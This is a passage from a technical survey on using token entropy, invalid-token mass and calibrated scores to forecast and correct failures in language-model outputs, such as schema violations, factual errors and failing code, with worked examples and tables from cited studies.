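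Entropy distinguished the first token of a wrong passage from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 for all four models. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. These passages were typically six to eight tokens long, so most wrong tokens had about the same entropy as correct ones.

Entropy can be low partway through a wrong answer because each probability depends on the text already written. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about where someone was born and divides its probability among the first tokens of several cities, so entropy is high. If the decoder draws "Mar", the next token is almost certainly "seille", and entropy drops to near zero even if the person was born in Lyon. The distribution now covers only what follows "Mar", so its entropy no longer reflects the uncertainty about the city.

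Entropy should also look normal after a violation. In the `age` example, entropy is 1.165 nats when the model might open a string instead of writing a number. Once it has written the quotation mark, the digit and the closing mark may both be nearly certain, so entropy looks normal even though invalid-token mass stays at 1 for the rest of the output.

A monitor that checks only the current entropy therefore has about one token in which to detect the mistake. To detect it later, the monitor must keep a record of the spike. Repairing the output requires resampling from the token where the spike occurred, because resampling from a later token leaves the mistake in the context. Averaging entropy over the whole passage works poorly because the later tokens dominate the average.

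Even an AUROC of 0.8 produces many false alarms when applied to single tokens. If the entropies of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the first wrong tokens would also flag about 12% of correct tokens. In a 150-token answer with one false phrase, that threshold would raise about 17 false alarms and have a 50% chance of catching the mistake. Snel and Oh also found that the result varied widely from one response to another.

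Unsupported passages probably often begin with a name or a number, where entropy tends to be high even when the model is right. Snel and Oh compared wrong tokens with all other tokens, not just with the first tokens of correct names and numbers, so the figure of 0.8 may overstate how well entropy detects errors.

*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that reason about images. Wrong reasoning had more frequent entropy spikes and longer stretches of low entropy, as one would expect if a spike leads to a confident continuation. The wrong claims were concentrated in the first 20% of the generated text, so a warning at that stage could save much of the remaining computation.

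### Spikes where nothing is wrong

Many spikes are choices between equally good tokens. In *HE-SNR*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured entropy over the ten most probable tokens in the text of 500 successful attempts to fix real software issues. The values cluster near ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and ln 3 ≈ 1.099, the entropies of an even choice among two or three tokens.

The examples come from a model with 560 billion parameters. At the opening quotation mark in `if __name__ == '__main__'`, it gives single and double marks a probability of 0.50 each, and Python accepts both. In another example, the model is equally likely to print a test's name first or its status first. A three-way tie among "with", "when" and "if" gives an entropy of 1.099 nats. The highest cluster, near ln 10 ≈ 2.303 nats, comes from arbitrary digits, such as line numbers in error messages, where all ten digits are equally likely.

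Random digits would dominate a score based on only a few tokens. If an output contains a random five-digit identifier with one token per digit, the mean of its five highest entropies could be 2.303 nats even if every other token had zero entropy.

The quotation mark example also shows why no threshold on entropy can separate harmless spikes from dangerous ones. JSON accepts only double quotation marks around strings. If a model writing JSON is evenly split between single and double marks where a string must begin, entropy is again 0.693 nats, but invalid-token mass is 0.50 instead of zero.

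### Calibration of code models since 2024

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of whether token probabilities match the success rate of generated code. The models it used, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, are now obsolete. They wrote functions, completed single lines and repaired bugs. Among the lines GPT-3.5 completed with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 across the tasks and confidence measures.

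Codex was well calibrated at predicting the next token, which is what it was trained to do. Its probabilities were therefore a reasonable guide to what a programmer would write next, but a poor one to whether the code would work.

Spiess and colleagues also report a skill score, which compares a forecast's Brier score B with that of always predicting the base rate p:

skill = 1 − B / (p(1 − p))

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for forecasting the base rate every time, and negative for anything worse than the base rate. For GPT-3.5's completed lines, of which 33% passed, the average token probability scored −0.87. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past results, raised this to 0.08. Across all tasks and measures, scaling reduced the average calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03, but the skill score of token probabilities never exceeded 0.15. In many cases the fitted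 curve simply moved every forecast close to the base rate, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse".

The fitted curves did not always transfer either. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve on completed lines, using the probability of the whole output, and applied it to entire functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

Later studies used different methods but reached similar conclusions. Gros and Devanbu studied lines and tokens instead of whole outputs and found that scaled token probabilities had a skill of at most 0.04. *Code Is More Than Text* replaced averages with sparse scores and improved the ranking, but didn't measure calibration. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested newer models and found that calibrated scores still predict little beyond the benchmark's pass rate. These studies all measure correctness by tests or by an exact match with a reference, so they don't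 show whether token probabilities are calibrated for syntax errors.

### How post-training changes entropy

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, human preferences and tasks with checkable answers. This post-training usually lowers entropy. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) finds that generated text has less uncertainty after instruction tuning in all 12 comparisons of models and tasks.

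Lower entropy does not by itself make a score worse at ranking. If training halved every entropy, the AUROC would stay the same and only the thresholds would need to change. The signal weakens if wrong outputs become as certain as right ones, and in factual question answering that does seem to happen. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 questions. They call an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. Their counts give these error rates among confident answers:

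| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The tuned models' accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower, but that drop is too small to explain the whole increase in confident errors. The chat template explains only part of it, because in a separate test the three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when given the same plain prompts. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones.

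Reinforcement learning can also make a model overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on maths problems raised the probabilities Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to both correct and incorrect responses, and that overconfidence was worse when entropy fell further.

The evidence for code is thinner. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared base and tuned versions of two code models and found that tuning can make a model more certain of failing programs without making the failures easier to detect. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered perplexity on the reference text overall but raised it on the highest-entropy tokens, where the model was least certain.

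Further training may change the positions of the spikes less than their heights. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning and tracked which 20% of token positions had the highest entropy. After 1,360 steps, the overlap with the base model's positions was still above 86%. A rule based on a model's highest-entropy tokens may therefore still work on its next version, while a fixed entropy threshold in nats probably needs refitting.

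Post-training also teaches models to follow formats, which can remove the violations a model makes when uncertain but leave habitual ones. The code fences that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced in Verma's pipeline look habitual, so a monitor that relies on entropy spikes could easily miss them.

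## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities of failure

An entropy threshold needs refitting after further training because the relationship between entropy and the failure rate is not fixed. An operator can estimate this relationship by running a validator on logged outputs and fitting a curve that converts entropy into a probability of failure. Most of the difficulty is in defining failure precisely and knowing when the curve no longer applies.

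### Choosing the target and labelling the log

Suppose the model has written t tokens and the output is still valid. Let s be the position of the first disallowed token, if there ever is one. A forecast at this point can refer to any of these events:

- the next token breaks the specification (s = t + 1);
- a violation occurs within the next k tokens (t < s ≤ t + k);
- the validator rejects the final output.

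If the decoder samples without a mask, the probability that the next token is invalid equals the invalid-token mass, m, and needs no fitting. The other two probabilities depend on text the model hasn't written yet, so a program has to learn them from past outputs.

To make the labels, the program replays each logged output through the checker and records s. For an integer field and the output `{"age": "3"}`, s is the position of the opening quotation mark before the 3. With k = 2, the labels are:

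| Text so far | Next token | Violation at next token | Within 2 tokens | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `{"` | `age` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `{"age` | `":` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `{"age":` | ` "` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program drops all later positions, since the output has already failed. If the length limit ends an output fewer than k tokens after some position, it is unknown whether a disallowed token would have followed, so the "within k" label at that position is missing rather than zero.

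The labels must come from the validator the application uses. Retries can also distort a log. In Verma's pipeline, every failure adds another attempt at the same question, so the log over-represents difficult questions. A curve fitted to all attempts will therefore overestimate how often first attempts fail.

A score can do very well on one target and badly on another. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that fall into a repetitive loop and continue to the token limit. A structured output that did this would be truncated, although their prompts asked for things like mathematics, code and medical reasoning. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked the marks in the test data.

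One score was the average entropy over recent tokens, with low entropy counted as risky because a looping model assigns a high probability to its next token. It ranked whole responses almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.997. De Negri and colleagues then set a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. Among the loops that the score flagged, the first alarm came before the loop only 8% to 12% of the time, compared with 17% to 34% for alarms at random positions. The median alarm came roughly 500 to 960 tokens after the loop had started. Even a rule that only checks whether a response reached the token limit, and so cannot give advance warning, had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

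Linear probes on hidden states did better. De Negri and colleagues trained them with labels that turn positive 256 tokens before the loop. For two of the three models, the first alarm came early in 59% and 66% of loops.

### Keeping related outputs together

With the "by the end" target, all tokens of one output share the same label. If a random split puts some of an output's tokens in the training data and the rest in the test data, a flexible model can learn to associate that output's field names or values with its label. It would then score well on the test data but fail on new outputs. The split must therefore keep all of an output's tokens together.

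Outputs for the same prompt should also stay together when the data is split, because they tend to fail together. De Negri and colleagues split their data this way. Zhang measured a correlation of 0.27 for the semantic parser. At that correlation, eight samples of one sentence give about as much information about the overall failure rate as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.27) ≈ 2.8 independent outputs.

Counting each token as a row exaggerates the amount of data. A log of 1,000 outputs with 100 tokens each has 100,000 rows, but if 2% of the outputs break the specification, it contains only 20 failures.

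### Fitting a curve to one score

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to a score x:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

The fitting program finds the values of a and b that minimise the log loss, which is the average over all outputs of −ln P for each output that failed and −ln(1 − P) for each that passed. Suppose x is the highest entropy in an output, and the fit gives a = −5 and b = 2. The risk is then 1.8% when the highest entropy is 0.5 nats, 6.5% at 1.165 nats, and 50% at 2.5 nats.

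Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the outputs by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the failure rate goes down. If four groups of equal size have failure rates of 0.4%, 3%, 2% and 12%, it merges the middle two and forecasts 0.4%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 12%. The method can fit any rising curve, but it is unreliable where failures are few. If none of the 300 lowest-scoring outputs failed, it forecasts a 0% risk for them, even though a true risk of 1% would produce the same result about one time in 20.

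Like Platt scaling, isotonic regression can't improve the ranking, and it can add ties.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on five open models' answers to mathematical word problems, predicting whether the final number is correct. Llama 3.1 8B solved 35% of the problems in GSMHard, the hardest set, but its average probability on the answer tokens was far higher, giving a calibration error of 0.622. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.064, and a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling, which divides the logits by a fitted temperature, reduced it to 0.091.

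Averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower calibration error than averaging over the answer alone in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. The reasoning a model has written almost entirely determines its answer, whether or not that reasoning is right.

For both Qwen3 models, the error of the answer probability before calibration was almost exactly the share of wrong answers. For example, it was 0.042 where 4.2% of answers were wrong. Assigning a probability of nearly 100% to every answer would give the same result, so much of the improvement from a fitted curve may be the bucket collapse that Spiess and colleagues described.

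Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement. Harder problem sets needed fewer examples, because a small sample was more likely to include confident mistakes. Specification violations are usually much rarer than wrong answers were in these tests. At a 2% violation rate, a sample of 50 outputs contains one violation on average, and 36% of such samples contain none.

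### Scores that learn from the pattern of entropies

Instead of choosing the mean or the maximum by hand, a program can learn how to combine the token probabilities. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, split the entropy at each step into the contributions of the most likely token, the second most likely, and so on. The contribution of the token with rank r is

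c_r = −p_r log₂ p_r

and the weighted entropy rate of an output is

W = β₀ + Σ β_r × (mean of c_r over the output) + Σ γ_r × (maximum of c_r over the output)

With 15 ranks this has 31 weights. Logistic regression fits them to answers that another language model has marked right or wrong. The β weights allow some ranks to count more than others, and the γ weights respond to single uncertain steps. Moslonka and colleagues trained the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on WebQuestions without retraining. The table compares its AUROC with that of plain mean entropy:

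| Model | TriviaQA, mean entropy | TriviaQA, learned | WebQuestions, mean entropy | WebQuestions, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.625 | 0.648 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4 | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.652 | 0.666 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.726 |

The learned weights raised AUROC by 0.069 on average on TriviaQA and by 0.040 on WebQuestions, so some of the gain is specific to the training questions. For Falcon 3, performance levelled off at eight to ten ranks, and commercial interfaces return that many. The score predicts factual errors, but like entropy, it doesn't depend on which tokens are allowed, so it would need extra information to predict violations.

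Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compare an output's entropies with those of answers known to be correct. They pool the token entropies of the correct answers and define F(h) as the share that are at most h. The score is

√(F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy))

If an output's mean entropy is higher than 60% of the pooled values and its highest entropy is higher than 99% of them, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99) ≈ 0.77. Turning this score into a probability of error still requires a calibration curve, because 0.77 does not mean a 77% risk.

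Villani and colleagues tested 80 combinations of model and question set, with 500 responses each. The entropies of right and wrong answers had significantly different distributions in 72 of the combinations, but the differences were small. In the median case, the cumulative distributions were at most 10 percentage points apart. For the two models with detailed results, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the score's AUROC averaged only about 0.005 higher than mean entropy's. Villani and colleagues used the same responses to build the reference distribution and to test the score.

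The method works about equally well without labels, which is an advantage when failures are rare. If few outputs are wrong, leaving them in the pool hardly changes F. However, its theory assumes that token entropies in a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fits JSON poorly, because entropy is near zero at a colon and high in a description. A separate reference distribution for each parser state might fit better.

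Gros and Devanbu trained probes to find the parts of a program that need repair. These probes can use the hidden states of a model other than the one that wrote the program. In one version, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model processes a program that GPT-4o wrote. The probe takes each token's hidden state from a middle layer, reduces it to 32 numbers, keeps the largest value of each number across the tokens in a line, and passes the result to a logistic regression.

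After Platt scaling, this probe had a Brier skill score of 0.19 for lines, meaning its squared error was about a fifth lower than that of always forecasting the base rate. The lowest token probability in each line had a skill score of 0.03. When Gros and Devanbu trained the probe on three collections of programming problems and tested it on the fourth, its skill score fell to between 0.00 and 0.08. They had refitted the Platt curve on the new collection, so the drop came from the probe being worse at telling good lines from bad ones rather than from a wrong base rate.

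All of these scores predict errors in content, not violations.

### A joint model of the three signals

For violations, a natural starting point is a logistic regression on entropy H, top-token probability P_top and invalid-token mass m, with the parser state c as context:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α_c + β ln(m / (1 − m)) + γ_c H + δ P_top

Here P is the probability of a violation within k tokens or by the end of the output. The parser state might be "after a field name" or "inside a string". Each state has its own α and γ, so entropy can have a larger weight where the grammar allows only one token.

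The log-odds of m work better here than m itself. For the next-token target under unmasked sampling, P equals m, and the formula reproduces this exactly with β = 1 and all other coefficients at zero. No choice of coefficients would do so if m entered directly. (In practice the program must keep m slightly away from 0 and 1, where the log-odds are infinite.)

This also gives a check on the data. If β isn't close to 1 when fitted to the next-token target, something is wrong with the checker or the probabilities. Temperature is a likely cause, because Moslonka and colleagues note that common interfaces compute log-probabilities at temperature 1 whatever temperature the decoder uses. Where only one allowed and one disallowed token have much probability, sampling at temperature 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so β would be near 2.

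The coefficients will be hard to interpret because probability on disallowed tokens (m) also raises entropy (H), as in the syntactic parser that Min and colleagues studied. A regression could therefore assign the same risk to either variable. Replacing H with the entropy among only the allowed tokens would remove most of this overlap.

No published study appears to have fitted a model to all three signals together to predict violations. The closest is Özgü and colleagues' predictor of whether the finished output will parse, but it doesn't use token probabilities. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) fits a logistic regression and a small neural network to log-probability and top-token probability, but it predicts errors on language tasks rather than specification violations. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) combines two signals with a fixed formula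 that raises a token's log-odds when entropy is high. It estimates whether the token is a plausible continuation, not whether a grammar permits it.

Combining several measures of uncertainty may add little. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) used logistic regression to combine up to six confidence scores, including two from token probabilities. Across 34 model-dataset pairs, this raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average. But none of the six scores used the probability assigned to disallowed tokens, which might add more because it is different information.

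To test how much entropy and m each improve the prediction, a researcher could sample ten unmasked outputs for each of 2,000 prompts, spread over several schemas and models, which would give about 400 violations at a 2% violation rate. The researcher would fit one model on parser state and length alone, then add entropy and top-token probability, and then add m, measuring log loss on new prompts each time. The researcher should also compare AUROC among outputs for the same prompt. A service could avoid computing the full set of allowed tokens if m adds little to entropy and parser state, or drop entropy if it adds nothing to m.

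### Few alarms are right when violations are rare

Suppose that 2% of outputs break the specification, and a detector catches 80% of the violations while also flagging 10% of valid outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Valid outputs | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alarms (14%) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag at most 1.6% of valid outputs while still catching 80% of violations.

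Whether 14% is good enough depends on when the alarm comes. Suppose a fraction f of the output already exists, and a retry always succeeds and uses as many tokens as one full output. Measured in full outputs, stopping now means generating 1 more. Continuing means generating 1 − f, plus another 1 if the output fails. If the probability of failure is P, the expected total is 1 − f + P, so stopping saves tokens on average only if P is greater than f. An alarm with a 14% chance of being right must therefore come in the first 14% of the output to save tokens. An operator needs calibrated probabilities to make this comparison.

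When a monitor checks every token, small false-alarm rates add up just as small hazards do. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of valid 500-token outputs would raise one. De Negri and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold according to the share of healthy responses that raise any alarm. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, a monitor using uncalibrated log-probabilities raised alarms on 63% of healthy token streams but only 42% of streams with a confident loop.

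Rare failures also make the Brier score look good. Always forecasting 2% already gives 0.0196, so the skill score is more informative here.

### When the failure rate changes

A curve fitted at one failure rate gives the wrong probabilities at another. Bayes' rule supplies a correction if only the rate has changed, meaning that violations still have the same distribution of scores as before and so do valid outputs. The odds of failure then change by the same factor as the base odds:

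new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose the curve gives an output a 30% risk of failure, and 20% of the outputs used to fit the curve failed. The service now uses a newer model that fails 2% of the time. The output's original odds of failure are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The base odds have fallen from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, so the new odds are 0.429 × 0.0204/0.25 = 0.035, or a 3.4% risk.

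| Risk at a 20% failure rate | Risk at a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 42% |

With Platt scaling, this only requires subtracting 2.5 from *a*. The order of the outputs stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but a rule that stops outputs when their risk reaches 50% would now stop far fewer of them.

The assumption that only the failure rate has changed is often wrong. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) counted parse failures in 53,888 programs from a base model and the same number from each of two further-trained versions. Two bracket errors accounted for more than 98% of failures in the trained versions, but only 12% of the base model's 216 failures. A stray closing bracket probably has different token probabilities from the base model's more varied mistakes. If so, failed outputs now score differently, and the service has to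 fit a new curve.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal risk control doesn't estimate the risk of an individual output. It sets a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen level α. The loss here could be 1 if the system accepts an output that breaks the specification and 0 otherwise. The system tries thresholds on n past outputs whose validity it knows and counts the violations V that each threshold would accept. By the rule that *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, states in its appendix, it then takes the loosest threshold for which

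(V + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The chance of accepting a violation on the next output is then at most α. With α = 1% and 999 past outputs, the threshold may let through up to nine violations. With fewer than 99 past outputs, even a threshold that lets through no violations cannot guarantee 1%, so the system has to reject everything.

The guarantee holds for any score, so it isn't evidence that the score is good. With a useless score, the system has to reject more outputs. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies the method to translations into temporal logic, notes that the method supplies neither the scoring function nor robustness to changes in the data. The guarantee also limits accepted violations as a share of all outputs, not of accepted outputs. If the system accepts half of its outputs and α is 1%, up to 2% of the accepted outputs may be violations.

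Kotte uses a stricter version that limits the failure rate among accepted outputs, with 90% confidence. This takes much more data. The simplest bound in that paper requires about 15,000 accepted outputs with no failures to certify a failure rate of at most 1%. For pass-or-fail outcomes, an exact binomial test at one fixed threshold would require only 230.

Some targets are out of reach without many rejections, even with a perfect score. If a share μ of outputs fail and at most α of the accepted ones may fail, the system must reject at least

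(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all outputs. This is because valid outputs must make up at least 1 − α of the accepted ones, and only 1 − μ of all outputs are valid. Reducing a failure rate of 20% to 2% therefore means rejecting at least 18% of outputs.

The guarantee also requires the past outputs and the next one to be exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this to mean that their joint distribution stays the same in any order. Outputs from a service with stable traffic roughly meet this condition if the log includes one output per prompt. Several changes break it:

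- A new schema changes which outputs count as violations, as Verma's relaxed length limits did.
- A new model changes both the scores and the failures.
- A new prompt can raise the scores while failures become rarer, as the chat template did in Lee's study of tool choice. A threshold on m set with the plain prompts could have rejected most of the readable chat answers.

Weighting can correct for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the risk for each input stays the same. It counts each past output more or less depending on how common its type of input has become. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, tested how often a system can still guarantee a low failure rate while accepting a minimum share of inputs. Given the exact weights, their method issued a certificate in 583 of 1,024 synthetic settings, and no certificate was wrong. With estimated weights,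 it issued only eight. A simpler method without a formal guarantee broke its limits by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings. On real data, where the inputs shifted from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles, their method issued no certificate.

A new mix of prompts might count as covariate shift, but a new model doesn't, because it changes the risk of failure for the same input. The same is true of a schema change that the input doesn't reflect.

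### Tests on new data and new models

Calibration curves sometimes transfer well and sometimes do great damage. Ma and colleagues fitted curves for the average answer probability on one model and problem set and applied them unchanged to another. The table gives the change in calibration error compared with no calibration, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic | Temperature |
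|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

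Curves fitted on the easier GSM8K problems helped on GSMHard, because the models were overconfident on both and any downward correction helped. Curves fitted on GSMHard usually lowered confidence too much on GSM8K. In the worst case, Llama's error on GSM8K rose from 0.166 to about 0.82. Llama also solved about 82% of those problems, so the transferred temperature had apparently pushed nearly every forecast of success close to 0%.

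De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on two sources of prompts held out of training. With the same thresholds, false alarms stayed below 1% of healthy responses, within the 5% limit. But the share of flagged loops with an early alarm fell from 59% to 20% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Mistral. A low false-alarm rate after the source of prompts changes therefore doesn't show that the monitor still gives useful warnings.

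When Kotte set conformal thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The new tasks were much harder, with average error rates of 40% to 84%, so any method would have had to reject at least a third of the outputs to meet the target. A monitor that kept learning from the true result of every output stayed within the target in all 16 cases by accepting outputs only when it could confirm that the risk was low.

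None of these experiments measured violations or changed only the schema, so we don't know how well a violation forecast transfers from one schema to another. Violations are easier to label than wrong answers, because the validator labels every finished output without extra work. A service can therefore detect within hours that its forecasts have drifted, and refit the curve. But if it stops every output it flags as risky, it cannot tell which of them would have been valid. Letting a random sample of the flagged outputs finish would supply the missing labels.

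## Experiments that act on the score during decoding

Predicting a failure is useful only if acting on the prediction improves the output. A system might run a check, resample a token or start again, but each of these takes extra computation, and some can replace a good output with a bad one. A score that ranks finished outputs well may therefore still make outputs worse when a decoder acts on it.

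### When acting pays

Let P be the probability that an output fails, L the loss from a failure that goes unnoticed, and c the cost of intervening. If the intervention always prevents the loss, it pays when

P × L > c, or equivalently P > c / L

If the loss from a failure is 50 times the loss from running a check, checking is worthwhile when the risk of failure is above 2%. The earlier rule for stopping an output partway is a special case, in which c is the fraction already written and L is one full output.

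Most interventions are less reliable than this. Suppose one repairs a share r of bad outputs and breaks a share b of good ones. It then pays when

P × r × L > c + (1 − P) × b × L

With b = 0.02, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.9% when r = 1, and it is 7.7% when r = 0.5.

Calibration matters most near the threshold for checking an output. If a score predicts a 1% chance of failure for outputs that fail 4% of the time, the system skips the check and loses an average of 2 per output, when checking would have limited the loss to 1. If the score predicts 60% for outputs that fail 30% of the time, the error is ten times larger but harmless, because the system checks those outputs either way.

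A score also has to beat the simple policy of checking everything. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 outputs fail, and a detector flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the good outputs. It then flags 121 outputs and misses six failures:

| Policy | Total cost if a check costs 1 | Total cost if a check costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Check flagged outputs | 421 | 312 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 100 |

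Checking everything is cheaper than using the detector once a check costs less than about 0.34.

### Pausing at uncertain tokens in code

*AdaDec* describes a decoder that pauses at uncertain tokens while generating code. In programs by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that failed their tests, median entropy was 1.26 nats at the steps where a program first departed from a correct solution, and 0.03 nats elsewhere. The study also ran nine models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters over reference solutions and recorded the rank each model gave the actual next token. Entropy correlated with this rank at 0.46 to 0.52, so the correct token tends to rank lower when entropy is high, though it is often still among the first few. A token counts as correct only if it matches the one reference program, so a different but equally good variable name counts as wrong.

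Each model gets its own threshold. A logistic regression predicts from the entropy H whether the top token matches the reference:

P(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁H))

A search finds the cutoff probability p* that classifies the most validation tokens correctly. Solving the formula for H converts it into a threshold in nats:

τ = (ln(p* / (1 − p*)) − β₀) / β₁

The thresholds range from 0.62 nats for Qwen3-1.7B to 1.32 for Qwen3-0.6B.

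The regression's average AUROC is 0.91, but most tokens in a program are easy to predict. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, about 89% of top tokens match the reference, so a rule that never paused would be right 89% of the time. The learned threshold is right 91% of the time. Judging by its precision and recall, it catches only about a third of the mismatches. It also gives a needless pause and a missed mistake equal weight, whereas the cost rule would weigh each by its consequences.

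When entropy exceeds τ, the decoder takes the three most probable tokens as candidates and extends each by up to five greedily decoded tokens. It keeps the candidate with the highest average log-probability, counting its extension, and uses no tests or grammar to choose. Suppose one candidate has probability 0.40 and is followed by five tokens at 0.60, while another has 0.30 and is followed by five tokens at 0.95. The averages are −0.58 and −0.24, so the decoder picks the second candidate, even though it is less probable on its own.

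The table shows the average change, relative to greedy decoding, in the share of problems solved and in seconds per problem. Beam search keeps three partial programs throughout decoding, and AdapT samples at a higher temperature at the start of each line. DevEval consists of tasks from existing code repositories.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DevEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | +3.1 points, +7.4 s | +4.0 points, +2.1 s | +1.5 points, +24.6 s |
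| AdapT | +1.4 points, +0.4 s | +0.6 points, +0.1 s | −0.5 points, +0.9 s |
| AdaDec | +3.6 points, +0.8 s | +7.6 points, +0.3 s | +4.5 points, +7.5 s |

AdaDec paused at about 7% of tokens. It took 12% longer than greedy decoding on HumanEval+ and 37% longer on DevEval.

Some of AdaDec's largest gains are on models that scored oddly low without it. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B solved 57% of HumanEval+ but only 29% of MBPP+, less than the 1.7B version solved. AdaDec raised the 29% to 47%. The study attributes some of AdaDec's shorter running times to fewer repetitive loops, so part of the gain may come from avoiding truncated programs. The study doesn't count truncated or unparsable outputs, so AdaDec's effect on violations is unknown.

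Pausing more often did not help. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, lowering the threshold by 0.5 nats raised the pause rate from 2.8% to 7.8% and cut the share of HumanEval+ problems solved from 65.2% to 63.4%. This is consistent with reranking sometimes replacing good tokens, although the difference is only three problems. The advantage of learned thresholds over a fixed 1.2 nats averaged 1.8 points, but for seven of the nine models it was only one to three problems.

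### Correction that makes programs worse

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tried to correct whole programs by three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Their trigger was a probe on the model's hidden state, trained to predict whether several solutions to the same problem would behave differently. They compared three responses to a high score:

- sample new programs until the score is low, up to five times;
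- sample new programs until one passes its tests, up to five times;
- use AdaDec's method for the whole program, if the probe gives a high score before the model has written any code.

The table shows the change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points:

| Model and problems | Until the score is low | Until tests pass | AdaDec's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HumanEval | −9.7 | +6.5 | +3.2 |
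| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, HumanEval | −3.2 | +6.5 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, HumanEval | −3.2 | +25.8 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BigCodeBench | −3.2 | +9.7 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, BigCodeBench | −3.9 | +7.7 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, BigCodeBench | +5.8 | +20.0 | +0.6 |

The HumanEval rows cover only 31 problems, so 3.2 points is a single problem. BigCodeBench has 155 problems and gives better evidence.

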